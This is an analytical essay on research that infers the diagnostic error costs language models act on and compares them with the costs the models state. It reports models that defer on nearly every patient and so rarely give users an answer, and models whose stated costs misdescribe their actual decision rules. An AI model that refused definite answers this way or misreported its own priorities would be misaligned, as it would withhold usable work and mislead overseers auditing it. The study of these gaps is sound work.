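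Noise alone can lower the score, even when the logit model describes the behaviour perfectly. The patient in the worked example would produce a match only 40 percent of the time with the smaller costs, and 87 percent with the larger ones. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that applies stable priorities inconsistently from one for which three costs are the wrong description.

A third possibility is that the model acts on a different probability from the one it stated in the separate conversation. The scores rise when the request for a decision includes the model's own earlier estimate. GPT-5 High then matches in every case, DeepSeek-R1 in 94.5 percent, GPT-5 Minimal in 86.9 percent and Llama in 85.0 percent. Part of the baseline shortfall therefore probably comes from this mismatch. It is hard to say how much, because adding the estimate also changes the recovered costs, and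 the higher scores are measured against those new costs.

The paper plots the recovered ratios without tabulating them, but one robustness check gives a rough idea of their size. When Yamin and colleagues averaged five probability answers for each patient, the ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost changed by a median of 0.033, or 1.9 percent. The ratio of deferral to false-positive cost changed by a median of 0.0035, or 1.6 percent. Those figures would fit a typical false negative that costs about 1.75 times as much as a false positive, and a deferral that costs about a fifth as much. This is approximate because the absolute and percentage medians may come from different models and domains. With such costs, a model should defer on anyone whose chance of illness is between about 12 and 78 percent. Such a system would be extremely cautious, even though it would weigh missed illness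 only moderately more than false alarms.

### Models that almost always defer

In several model-domain pairs, the model deferred on almost every patient, so the recovered cost of a deferral was close to zero relative to that of a false positive. Yamin and colleagues call such policies near-degenerate. They interpret them as a sign that the model penalizes a wrong diagnosis so heavily that it defers by default.

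The wording of the prompt allows a simpler explanation. A language model defers by answering "no" when asked whether it can decide, and the prompt doesn't mention another test, a colleague or a penalty for waiting. The model might answer "no" simply because a short description leaves room for doubt. The logit model cannot represent that reason, so it treats the answer as a choice and assigns a low cost to deferral.

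A model can also get an excellent consistency score simply by giving nearly every patient the same answer. For example, 100 patients might have probabilities of illness between 5 and 90 percent, with a cost of 1 for a false positive and 0.04 for a deferral. If a false negative costs 1, deferring is best from 4 to 96 percent. If it costs 100, deferring is best from 0.04 to 96 percent. Deferral is therefore best for all 100 patients under either set of costs. A model that defers on 98 of them scores 98 percent under both, even though one set treats the two errors as equally bad and the other treats a false negative as 100 times worse. A rule that always predicts deferral also scores 98 percent. A consistency score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the share of the model's most common answer.

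This matters most for diabetes, where the two highest scores in the table appear. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest shift in choices between neighbouring risk groups. On diabetes it was 0.000 for GPT-5 Minimal and 0.010 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.104 and 0.192 on heart disease, so their diabetes decisions hardly responded to risk. When the prompt included GPT-5 Minimal's own probability, its diabetes score fell from 98.6 to 72.0 percent, which also suggests that the original score owed more to repetition than to weighing costs. Leaving diabetes out lowers the averages to 76.7 percent for GPT-5 Minimal, 72.8 for GPT-5 High, 66.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 56.6 for Llama. The order stays the same, but the gap between the two GPT-5 settings roughly halves.

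Constant deferral also makes the ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost hard to estimate. If a model never rules out illness, raising cFN always makes its decisions more probable, because a higher cFN makes ruling out illness a worse option, so no finite value fits best. The same is true of cFP if the model never diagnoses anyone. For a model that always defers, both costs can grow without limit, and the data don't determine their ratio. We learn only that deferral has a low cost compared with either error.

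A few definite answers reveal only a little about how a model weighs missed illness against false alarms. If the model defers on 98 percent of 1,000 answers, only 20 definite answers remain. Each patient appears five times in this study, so those 20 could come from as few as four patients.

The three-action fit does not use the forced answer that the model gives even when it defers, though that answer could improve the estimate. A separate two-action fit to the forced answers, as in the triage paper, would use every patient to locate the model's threshold between diagnosing and ruling out. This would give a much more reliable ratio, but it would measure something slightly different, since the model might weigh errors differently when it cannot defer.

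The same difficulty arises outside medicine. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences that models state with the ones their choices reveal. When the models could abstain, they did so often enough to push the correlation between the two to around zero or below. Such a low correlation is weak evidence of which option a model prefers, because the model mostly abstained.

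### Whether recovered costs are preferences

A program that fits costs will return three numbers for any set of decisions, even decisions that have nothing to do with costs. Suppose a model chooses each action a third of the time, whatever the patient's risk. The best-fitting costs are then all zero, but in a finite sample the estimates will be small random numbers whose ratio might be 8:1 or 1:8. Or suppose a company has trained its model to hedge whenever a question sounds medical. The fitted deferral cost will be low, even though the model never compared deferring with anything else. One can therefore fairly object that recovered costs may only redescribe behaviour in the language of preferences.

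The description can fail to fit a model's decisions, because one set of three costs has to cover every patient in a domain. For Llama on heart disease, it gets about half the decisions wrong. In the February paper, Yamin and colleagues explain that they let the costs depend only on the action and the illness, and not on other facts about the patient, because separate costs for each patient could explain any decision by setting the cost of the chosen action to zero. The drawback is that a doctor may reasonably think it worse to miss heart disease in a patient of 40 than in one of 90. A model that made the same distinction would look inconsistent under this method, even if it applied the distinction perfectly.

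Predicting new results is a harder test than fitting existing data. Yamin and colleagues used recovered costs to forecast how much a change of prompt would reduce a language model's losses. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in settings they had left out when fitting their statistical model. They worked with three subject areas (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments) and stated each decision rule in three ways, as a probability threshold, as error costs or as a bet. They fitted the statistical model to two of the subject areas and two of the ways of stating the rule, then predicted decisions for the third of each. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable language models, with areas under the ROC curve close to 1, but much worse for weaker ones.

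These results support the probability half of the method more than the cost half. In the tests on unseen settings, the prompt specified which threshold, costs or odds to use. Good predictions therefore show that capable models combine a fairly stable probability estimate with an instruction, but not that a model has stable costs of its own when it is given none.

There is also evidence that preferences fitted to a model's choices can predict similar choices well but have little influence on its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88 percent for every model in every area. The study then tested the same rankings in behavioural experiments and found a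 gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour.

This finding is a limited challenge to recovered medical costs. Yamin and colleagues contrast their approach with work that asks models to compare outcomes directly, such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. They infer costs from diagnostic decisions and use them to describe diagnostic decisions, which requires much less generalization. But the result is a reason not to treat a ratio recovered from heart-disease cases as the model's general attitude to missed illness. The method estimates a separate ratio for each domain, and these ratios need not agree.

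In reply to the objection, they say that their black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can describe observable behaviour but not the internal mechanisms that produce it. On this reading, "the model acts as if a missed illness were twice as bad as a false alarm" is a way to summarize and predict the model's decisions. It does not imply that the model holds a value, or that the number 2 exists anywhere inside it.

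Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder describe this view without committing themselves to it, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. The disagreement matters little to a hospital that wants to know how many emergencies a system will miss, but more to someone who expects the costs the system acts on to stay the same when the situation changes.

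In the medical results, adding a model's own estimate to the prompt raises its recovered deferral cost. If the model had a settled view of how bad a deferral is, including the estimate should not change that cost. The recovered costs therefore apply only to a model with a particular prompt, and an auditor who wants to know how a deployed system weighs errors has to recover them with the prompt that system uses.

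## Asking a model which costs it applies

Recovering a model's costs requires a probability and a decision for each of hundreds of patients, and an auditor has to repeat the work whenever the prompt changes. Asking the model takes much less work, but the answer is useful only if it is accurate. In the revealed-preferences paper, Yamin and colleagues asked the same four models for their costs and found that the answers matched the models' decisions poorly. This is a good reason not to rely on such answers, but it doesn't settle whether the models are unable to describe their own decisions, because the researchers asked a slightly different question.

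### Two ways of asking

One prompt, which the paper calls global, mentions no patient. It describes the model as helping to design a clinical decision support system for a condition such as colic, and it defines a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The model must then state what the relative costs of the three should be, using three numbers that are higher for worse outcomes. As before, only the ratios between the numbers matter.

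The other prompt, called case-specific, first describes a patient and then asks what the costs should be for that patient. A model can therefore give different costs for a young patient and a very old one, a difference that a single set of recovered costs cannot capture.

Yamin and colleagues then calculate the consistency score for the model's baseline decisions again, with the stated costs in place of the recovered ones.

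### How well the answers matched the decisions

In all four models, the stated ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost tended to be larger than the recovered one. The two GPT-5 settings also overstated the cost of a deferral relative to a false positive. The consistency scores, averaged over the four domains, were as follows.

| Model | Global self-report | Case-specific self-report | Recovered costs |
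|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

GPT-5 Minimal's reports predicted its decisions worse than random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time.

Including the patient's case did not reliably improve the score. Across the 16 model-domain pairs, the case-specific score was higher than the global one in eight, lower in six and the same in two. Llama gained the most, rising from 47 to 68 percent on heart disease. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, falling from 34 to 9.1 percent on diabetes, and this drop accounts for most of the fall in its average.

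The scores don't measure how exaggerated a stated ratio is. Suppose a model acts on a ratio of 2:1 but reports 10:1, and has no option to defer. Its real threshold is 33 percent and the reported ratio implies one of 9 percent, so the report gives the wrong prediction only for patients between those two values. If 20 patients out of 100 fall there, the report scores 80 percent. If none do, it scores 100 percent, even though the stated ratio is five times too high.

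### How a self-report can score zero

On diabetes, GPT-5 Minimal's self-reports matched none of its decisions under either prompt, while its recovered costs matched 98.6 percent. A model that nearly always defers can produce this gap with one misjudged number, so the gap does not necessarily show a complete failure of self-knowledge.

Suppose the model gives a cost of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 2 for a deferral. A positive diagnosis costs at most 1 on average, so deferring is never the best action. A model that always defers therefore takes the wrong action for every patient and scores zero.

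If the model had given 0.05 instead of 2 as the cost of deferring, deferring would be the best action for nearly every patient, and the same decisions would match the best action almost every time. Both answers have a 5:1 ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost. The zero therefore probably reflects a stated deferral cost far too high for a model that deferred so freely. It is almost no evidence of whether the model exaggerated the harm of a missed illness.

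Since the diabetes scores depend so heavily on constant deferral, it is worth recalculating the averages without them.

| Model, diabetes left out | Global self-report | Case-specific self-report | Recovered costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 32.3% | 37.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 High | 64.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 59.0% | 66.5% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.7% | 40.1% | 66.4% |

The self-reports of GPT-5 Minimal and DeepSeek-R1 still describe their decisions much less accurately than the costs recovered from those decisions. The gap shrinks to about eight points for GPT-5 High. It reverses for Llama, whose self-reports describe its decisions better than its recovered costs do.

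### What costs should be and what they are

The main text of the paper says that the researchers asked models which cost ratios they "are using", but in the prompts in the appendix, the researchers asked what the costs *should* be. These questions can have different correct answers. A doctor on a committee that writes a sepsis protocol might sincerely recommend treating a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, but in her own practice start treatment only at a probability of 30 percent, which implies a ratio of 2.3:1. That difference wouldn't make her recommendation a false report, because she wasn't describing her own practice.

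The wording could also partly explain why the stated ratios were too high. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. Asking what costs should be invites such an answer, and a model can take one from medical writing.

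A model asked instead which costs it is using may well give the same textbook numbers, but Yamin and colleagues did not test this. The mismatch they found shows only that models recommend one set of costs and act on another. This still matters to hospitals, because an administrator who asks about a system's priorities could easily phrase the question the same way and take the answer as a description of what the system does.

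The prompts also describe deferral differently. The self-report prompts define it as declining to diagnose and "deferring to further testing", a familiar step with a moderate cost. The baseline prompt doesn't mention further testing, so a "no" there may mean only that the description gives too little information to decide. A model could answer "no" for that reason and, without contradiction, rate extra tests as fairly costly. Its stated deferral cost would then look badly wrong, even though the two answers concern different things.

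Both self-report prompts ask for three exact numbers and don't let the model answer that it depends on the case. Mahajan and colleagues found that when models could give a neutral answer to abstract questions about values, their remaining stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices, because the neutral option removed comparisons on which the models had only a weak view or none. Some of the costs that models reported in the medical study may likewise be guesses.

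### Comparing reports with fitted costs

The recovered costs have an advantage over the self-reports, because Yamin and colleagues appear to score them on the same decisions they fitted them to. The formulas for the fit and the score both cover all the cases, and neither the main text nor the appendix describes a held-out test set. Fitting three numbers to about 1,000 answers leaves little room for overfitting, so this wouldn't explain the 58-point gap for GPT-5 Minimal. The larger advantage comes from using the model's behavior at all. If a model nearly always defers on diabetes, the fitted deferral cost reflects that, whereas the self-report is made without any decisions to draw on.

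*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It fits a model's preferences to one set of responses, then uses them to predict the outcomes of separate economic games without adjusting anything to the choices in those games. The comparison covers only the last round of each game, when players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned. Preferences that fit one task can therefore fail on another, and a self-report shouldn't count as wrong merely because it predicts less accurately than numbers fitted to the task being tested.

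Even with their advantage, the recovered costs lose to at least one self-report in four of the 16 pairs.

| Model and domain | Global self-report | Case-specific self-report | Recovered costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout, heart disease | 47.0% | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout, fever | 64.0% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout, infant crying | 66.0% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 High, infant crying | 64.4% | 65.0% | 60.8% |

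Costs fitted to a model's decisions can match fewer of those decisions than costs the model stated. The fitting program looks for the costs that make the decisions most probable, which aren't necessarily the costs that match the most decisions. A few very surprising decisions, such as ruling out illness when its probability is 90 percent, can pull the estimate away from those costs. A case-specific report also has a different set of costs for each patient, so it can fit patterns that a single set cannot.

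The small leads on infant crying could be due to chance. Most of the self-report scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each comes from 200 decisions and has a standard error of a little over three points. Llama's leads of 9 points on fever and 18 on heart disease are less likely to be due to chance, but they don't show that Llama reports its own costs unusually accurately, because its recovered costs fit poorly and are easy to beat.

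A fairer test would ask about the model's own behaviour, with a question such as "When you decide cases like this one, how many times worse than a false alarm do you treat a missed illness?" It would describe deferral in the same words as the decision prompt. It could also ask for probability thresholds instead of costs, since a model might be able to give its rough thresholds but not convert them into a ratio. If a model gave thresholds of 10 percent, below which it rules out illness, and 60 percent, above which it diagnoses, the formulas for the deferral range would give costs of 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.4 for a deferral.

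Researchers could then infer a model's costs from its decisions on half the patients and test how well the inferred and stated costs each predict its decisions on the other half. They should also test how well other models' stated costs predict those decisions. If DeepSeek-R1's stated costs predict GPT-5's decisions as well as GPT-5's own do, GPT-5 is probably repeating general medical opinion.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

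Outside medicine, stated preferences sometimes predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two companies. They asked each model to choose the entity it preferred from every possible pair of 72 that could receive donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to. The rankings from the models' stated preferences and from their donation advice agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved entities they liked less.

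The preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for the entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools such as web search, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

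Asking which charity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking it which charity a user should support, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree. Asking about the costs of errors is much less like asking for a diagnosis, which a model could give without weighing costs. The donation results also concern rankings. A model could correctly rank missed illness as worse than false alarms in every domain but still be wrong about the ratio of their costs by a factor of five.

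### Training a model on known weights

The medical study has no independent record of the costs a model really uses, so when a stated ratio disagrees with a recovered one, either the report or the recovery could be wrong. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by giving models preferences that the researchers chose.

The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options varied in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each decision maker. The training data never included the weights. Because the weights were random, a decision maker was as likely to want low ceilings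 as high ones, so the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense.

After training, the researchers had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. This question is about the weights in use, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know than what the weights should be. The stated and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' stated weights correlated with these learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' answers contained information about their new preferences.

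Further training improved the reports. When the researchers trained the models on correct answers for half of the decision makers and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports also improved for choices where the models had never received artificial preferences, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These natural preferences are the closest parallel to the medical costs, which nobody set on purpose either. However, common sense may account for part of the agreement, since a model that chooses by common sense and describes common sense will look accurate.

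A correlation can also be high when the reported numbers are far too large. Suppose a model acts on cost ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four diseases but reports 5, 10, 15 and 20. The correlation is perfect, but every reported ratio is five times too high. The model would start to diagnose at probabilities of 50, 33, 25 and 20 percent, while its reported ratios would imply thresholds of about 17, 9, 6 and 5 percent. The results from Plunkett and colleagues are thus compatible with the exaggeration in the medical study, since models may correctly report which things count for more but not how much more.

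Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to make the right choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between target weights and behaviour. Only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately, and the reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up negatively correlated with their behaviour. In a separate training run of the 32-billion model, behaviour improved from 0.82 at an early stage to 0.92 later in training, while the accuracy of reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Plunkett worked on both papers, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it shows that the result depends strongly on a model's size and training.

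This suggests that a company could train a medical model to apply particular costs correctly and still get a wrong answer when it asks the model what those costs are. There may be ways to keep a model's reports consistent with its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which features of a prompt had influenced them, using explanations that described an earlier version of the model. The trained models' explanations often matched their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour described in the training explanations, but only while those explanations remained sufficiently correlated with the current behaviour.

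### Accurate reports and self-knowledge

A model's report can be accurate without coming from the process that produces its decisions. A model might report 10:1 because that ratio appears in textbooks, and also happen to act on 10:1. If a developer then trained it to act on 3:1, it would still report 10:1. Atkinson and colleagues therefore consider a self-report trustworthy only if it matches behaviour and the same internal process causes both. To look for a shared cause, they compared which parts of a model's added training weights mattered most for making choices and for reporting preferences. In 32 pairs of models, the similarity averaged 0.34 for those with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. This check requires access to a model's internals, so an outside auditor couldn't run it on GPT-5.

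Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical about claims that models can observe their own internal states. In one type of study they re-examined, researchers derive labels from a model's internal activity and ask the model to predict them from a few examples. Success is supposed to show that the model has access to its own states, but they found that simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better. The medical self-reports need the same control, because someone who knew only the name of the disease could often guess that a model will call a missed case much worse than a false alarm.

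Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the random weights in *Self-Interpretability* largely rule out that kind of guessing, but they add that the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training instead of observing the decision as they make it. A correct stored fact would be enough for many purposes. It is less useful for medical costs, because the costs that explain a model's decisions change when the prompt includes a probability. A stored answer such as "I treat a missed illness as three times as bad" could be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

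### Whether clinicians know their own weights

Doctors and nurses may also be unable to state their priorities accurately, and researchers have long studied their decisions in a similar way. In judgement analysis, clinicians assess many short case descriptions that vary in details such as pain or mobility, and a regression estimates how much each detail affected their judgements. A protocol for a study of physicians, *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, notes that such a regression can predict judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking. The same caution applies to a language model's recovered costs. The protocol also analyses treatment decisions and judged probabilities separately, to distinguish a mistaken estimate from an unusual priority.

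The weight clinicians give each factor depends on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners in Ireland assessed people with chronic low back pain. The doctors gave more weight to current pain and mobility when judging how severe a case was at the time, and more to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. A doctor's correct description of her weights for one judgement would be wrong for the other. The same problem arises with language models when one prompt is about further testing and another is about whether they can decide.

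To measure self-insight, researchers also ask people for their weights and compare them with the estimated ones. Plunkett and colleagues cite studies of human decisions that reached conflicting conclusions, and give about 0.80 as the highest correlation found. Their models came close to that after practice. But these weights describe how much each piece of information matters, whereas a cost ratio determines how likely an illness must be before someone acts. A doctor could know that a high fever affects her judgement twice as much as a cough does, but not know whether she starts treatment when the probability of illness is 10 percent or 30 percent.

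Yamin and colleagues did not give their prompts to doctors, so their study has no human score to compare with the models' 24 to 60 percent. A study could get one by having doctors answer the same two prompts and then decide the same 200 cases. Like the models, doctors might recommend a higher ratio than the one they act on.

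## Telling a model which costs to use in diagnosis

A hospital that writes its own costs into a prompt may not care which costs the model would otherwise have used, as long as the model follows the instruction. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions by giving explicit costs to the four models in the revealed-preferences paper and inferring the costs behind their new decisions. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but by very uneven amounts, and sometimes they moved away. Some of this unevenness may come from the wording of the prompt or from how the paper measures movement.

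### The wording of the cost prompt

The cost prompt describes a patient, asks about the condition and tells the model to consider a "loss function". It lists one number for predicting that the condition is absent when it is present, one for the opposite mistake and one for deferring. Like the baseline prompt, it then asks whether the model can decide, this time "given this loss function", and what the model would decide if it had to. The prompt doesn't mention thresholds, ask for a probability or tell the model to minimize the loss, so the model has to work out how the numbers should affect its decision.

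The prompt's wording can conflict with the instruction to use the costs, because it explains that "yes" means the patient is *likely* to have the condition. Suppose the costs are 1 for a false positive, 8 for a false negative and 1 for a deferral. Deferring then never has the lowest expected cost, and the model should say "yes" whenever the chance of disease is above 11 percent. If it puts the chance of heart disease at 20 percent, it should say "yes", but few people would describe a 20 percent chance as likely. A model that answers the question as worded will say "no" and look as if it had ignored the costs. A question about an action, such as whether to order an ultrasound scan, would avoid the conflict.

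The prompt also defines the total loss as the loss from a wrong prediction plus the deferral cost if the model defers. The researchers count only the deferral cost when they score a deferral. But the model has to give an answer even when it defers, so it could take the formula to mean that deferring adds to the cost of that answer. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a missed illness costs 5 and a deferral costs 0.4. For a patient with a 30 percent chance of illness, deferring costs 0.40 under the researchers' scoring and is the best choice. Under the literal reading, it costs 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10. Deferring is then never the best choice, because it always adds 0.40 to the cost of answering. A model that took the formula literally would stop deferring, and its recovered deferral cost would be too high.

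Finally, the baseline prompt ends with a sample answer in which the model cannot decide, while the sample answer ending the cost prompt shows a model that can. Both samples are there only to illustrate the format, but a model may lean towards whatever the sample shows. If a model defers less under the cost prompt than under the baseline prompt, the sample could be part of the reason.

### Measuring progress towards the requested costs

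For each set of requested costs, the researchers fit costs to the model's new decisions, with the same method and the same plain probabilities as for the baseline. This gives three versions of each ratio: the baseline ratio, the requested ratio and the steered ratio, which is the one recovered after the cost prompt. Their measure of progress simplifies to

progress = log(steered / baseline) / log(requested / baseline).

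A score of 0 means the ratio hasn't changed, and a score of 1 means it has reached the requested value. Suppose the baseline ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost is 2 and the user asks for 8, which is two doublings away. A steered ratio of 4 is one doubling and scores 0.5. A steered ratio of 16 is three doublings and scores 1.5, so the model has overshot. A steered ratio of 1 is a halving and scores −0.5, a move in the wrong direction.

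Yamin and colleagues count a score between 0.8 and 1.2 as approximately on target. In this example, that range covers steered ratios from about 6.1 to 10.6, or decision thresholds from about 14 percent down to 9 percent.

The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the target. If the baseline ratio is 7.5 and the user asks for 8, a steered ratio of 7 scores −1.1, which indicates a large move in the wrong direction, and a steered ratio of 9 scores 2.8, which indicates a large overshoot. Yet the thresholds for all these ratios lie between 10 and 12.5 percent, so very few patients would get a different decision. Only steered ratios between about 7.9 and 8.1 would count as on target, and an estimate from a few hundred patients is unlikely to be that precise. If the baseline equals the target, the score is undefined.

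The measure's scores are too high when the baseline is very far from the target. This can happen with deferral costs, because some models deferred on almost every patient under the baseline prompt. Suppose the baseline deferral cost is 0.01 times the false-positive cost and the user asks for 0.4. A steered value of 0.2 scores 0.81 and counts as on target, though it is half what the user asked for. With a false-negative cost of 5, that model would defer on patients with a 4 to 80 percent chance of illness, when it should defer only between 8 and 60 percent.

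The appendix describes a slightly different formula, the share of the original distance to the target that the model has closed. It gives 0.5 for steered ratios of both 4 and 16, because both are one doubling away from the target of 8. This share can't exceed 1, although the caption describes values above 1 as overshooting. The formula in the main text doesn't have this problem.

### How the models responded

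Both ratios usually moved in the right direction across the costs that the researchers requested. Some moved part of the way, some came close to the target and some overshot it, but a sizable minority moved the wrong way. The paper doesn't list the sets of costs, but the statistics for its later tests are consistent with 96 settings, which would be six sets for each of the 16 model-domain pairs.

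Of the four models, GPT-5 High was the most likely to land approximately on target. GPT-5 Minimal was the most likely to move in the right direction but not far enough. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. These comparisons are relative, so they don't mean that GPT-5 High usually hit the target or that DeepSeek-R1 usually moved the wrong way.

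GPT-5 High did better than GPT-5 Minimal, which suggests that more reasoning helps a model turn costs into a threshold. But reasoning alone can't be enough, because DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers and moved in the wrong direction most often. All four models date from 2025. Yamin and colleagues apply cost ratios to newer models in their triage paper.

Wrong-direction moves were more common for the ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost than for the deferral ratio. This may be partly because several baseline deferral costs were close to zero and could hardly fall any further. Any prompt that made the models with these baselines answer more often would have moved the deferral ratio in the right direction, unless the requested deferral cost was also close to zero.

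When a model defers on nearly everyone, its baseline ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost is poorly determined, and so is the progress score calculated from it. The same can happen after the cost prompt, even if the model does exactly what it should. Suppose the prompt sets costs of 1 for a false positive, 8 for a false negative and 0.05 for a deferral. A model that follows these costs defers on everyone whose chance of illness is between 0.6 and 95 percent, which leaves hardly any definite answers. The estimate of its steered ratio could then take almost any value, including one on the wrong side of the baseline.

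Another possible explanation for Llama's overshooting is that the cost prompt changes its probabilities. The researchers assume that it doesn't, but Llama's stated probabilities shifted more than those of the other models when a question mentioned costs. Suppose a user asks for a ratio of 8, and Llama adopts it exactly but also doubles its odds of illness because the prompt makes a missed case sound serious. Its threshold for diagnosis, measured by the probabilities it gives without the cost prompt, will then fall from 11 percent to 6 percent. An analyst who uses those probabilities will infer a ratio of 16 and record an overshoot.

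However, the researchers saw similar patterns when they repeated the steering analysis with probabilities from a question that listed the costs. If double counting explained all of Llama's overshooting, much of the overshooting should have disappeared. The published shifts also don't show direction, so this explanation remains a guess.

A model can score well on one ratio and fail badly on the other. If a user sets costs of 1 for a false alarm, 8 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, the model should defer when the chance of illness is between 6 and 50 percent. A model that uses the right error costs but a deferral cost of 0.05 gets a perfect score on the ratio of the two error costs, yet it defers between 0.6 and 95 percent and rarely gives the user an answer.

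### Consistency with the adopted costs

The paper also reports consistency scores for the decisions made under cost prompts. These scores compare each decision with the best action under the costs recovered after the prompt, not the costs the prompt requested, so they don't measure whether the model obeyed the prompt.

Suppose a user asks for a ratio of 8:1, but the model applies 2:1 to every patient. The researchers recover 2:1, and the model scores 100 percent because all its decisions match that ratio. If 25 of 100 patients have a chance of illness between 11 and 33 percent, the model misclassifies all 25 by the user's standard, so a score for following the user's ratio would be 75 percent. The paper doesn't report such a score.

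| Model | Baseline prompt | Cost prompt | Cost prompt, diabetes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 77.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

Stating the costs made Llama much more consistent, raising its score from 49.5 to 88.5 percent on heart disease and from 60.3 to 84.8 percent on infant crying. Excluding diabetes, it was the most consistent of the four models under cost prompts, but also the most likely to overshoot. Llama therefore seems to have followed a fairly stable rule that often differed from the one in the prompt.

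GPT-5 Minimal's consistency score of 99.5 percent for diabetes under cost prompts may be high only because the model gave nearly every patient the same answer. In the other three domains, its average fell from 76.7 to 70.0 percent, so the explicit costs may have made its decisions less consistent. Averaged over the four models, consistency under cost prompts was 85.3 percent for heart disease, 81.5 for diabetes, 71.4 for infant crying and 66.9 for fever.

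### Predicting how much a cost prompt helps

Progress scores show how far the recovered costs moved, but a user cares more about how much better the decisions became. Yamin and colleagues measure this as the percentage by which a cost prompt reduces the total loss, counted with the requested costs and the patients' true outcomes. They then test whether the recovered costs could have predicted the reduction. For each model, domain and set of requested costs, they

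1. take the model's elicited probabilities and its baseline recovered costs, and work out the decisions of a perfectly consistent decision maker who has both,
2. replace the baseline costs with the requested ones, keep the probabilities the same, and work out the decisions again,
3. calculate the percentage by which the loss falls between these two sets of simulated decisions, which is the predicted gain from full adoption,
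4. calculate the same percentage for the model's real decisions before and after the cost prompt, which is the actual gain.

They also predict the gain from the costs that the model actually adopted, by replacing the baseline costs with the costs recovered after the prompt.

An invented group of 100 patients shows how the two predictions differ. Forty have a 5 percent chance of illness, 20 have a 15 percent chance, 20 have a 25 percent chance and 20 have a 60 percent chance, and the outcomes match these probabilities exactly. The model cannot defer. Its baseline ratio is 2, so it diagnoses only the patients at 60 percent. It misses 10 illnesses and raises 8 false alarms. At the requested costs of 1 per false alarm and 8 per missed illness, the total is 88. The table gives the results at the steered ratios from the earlier example.

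| Steered ratio | Progress score | Decision threshold | Total cost | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 88 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20% | 63 | 28% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 11% | 56 | 36% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 6% | 56 | 36% |

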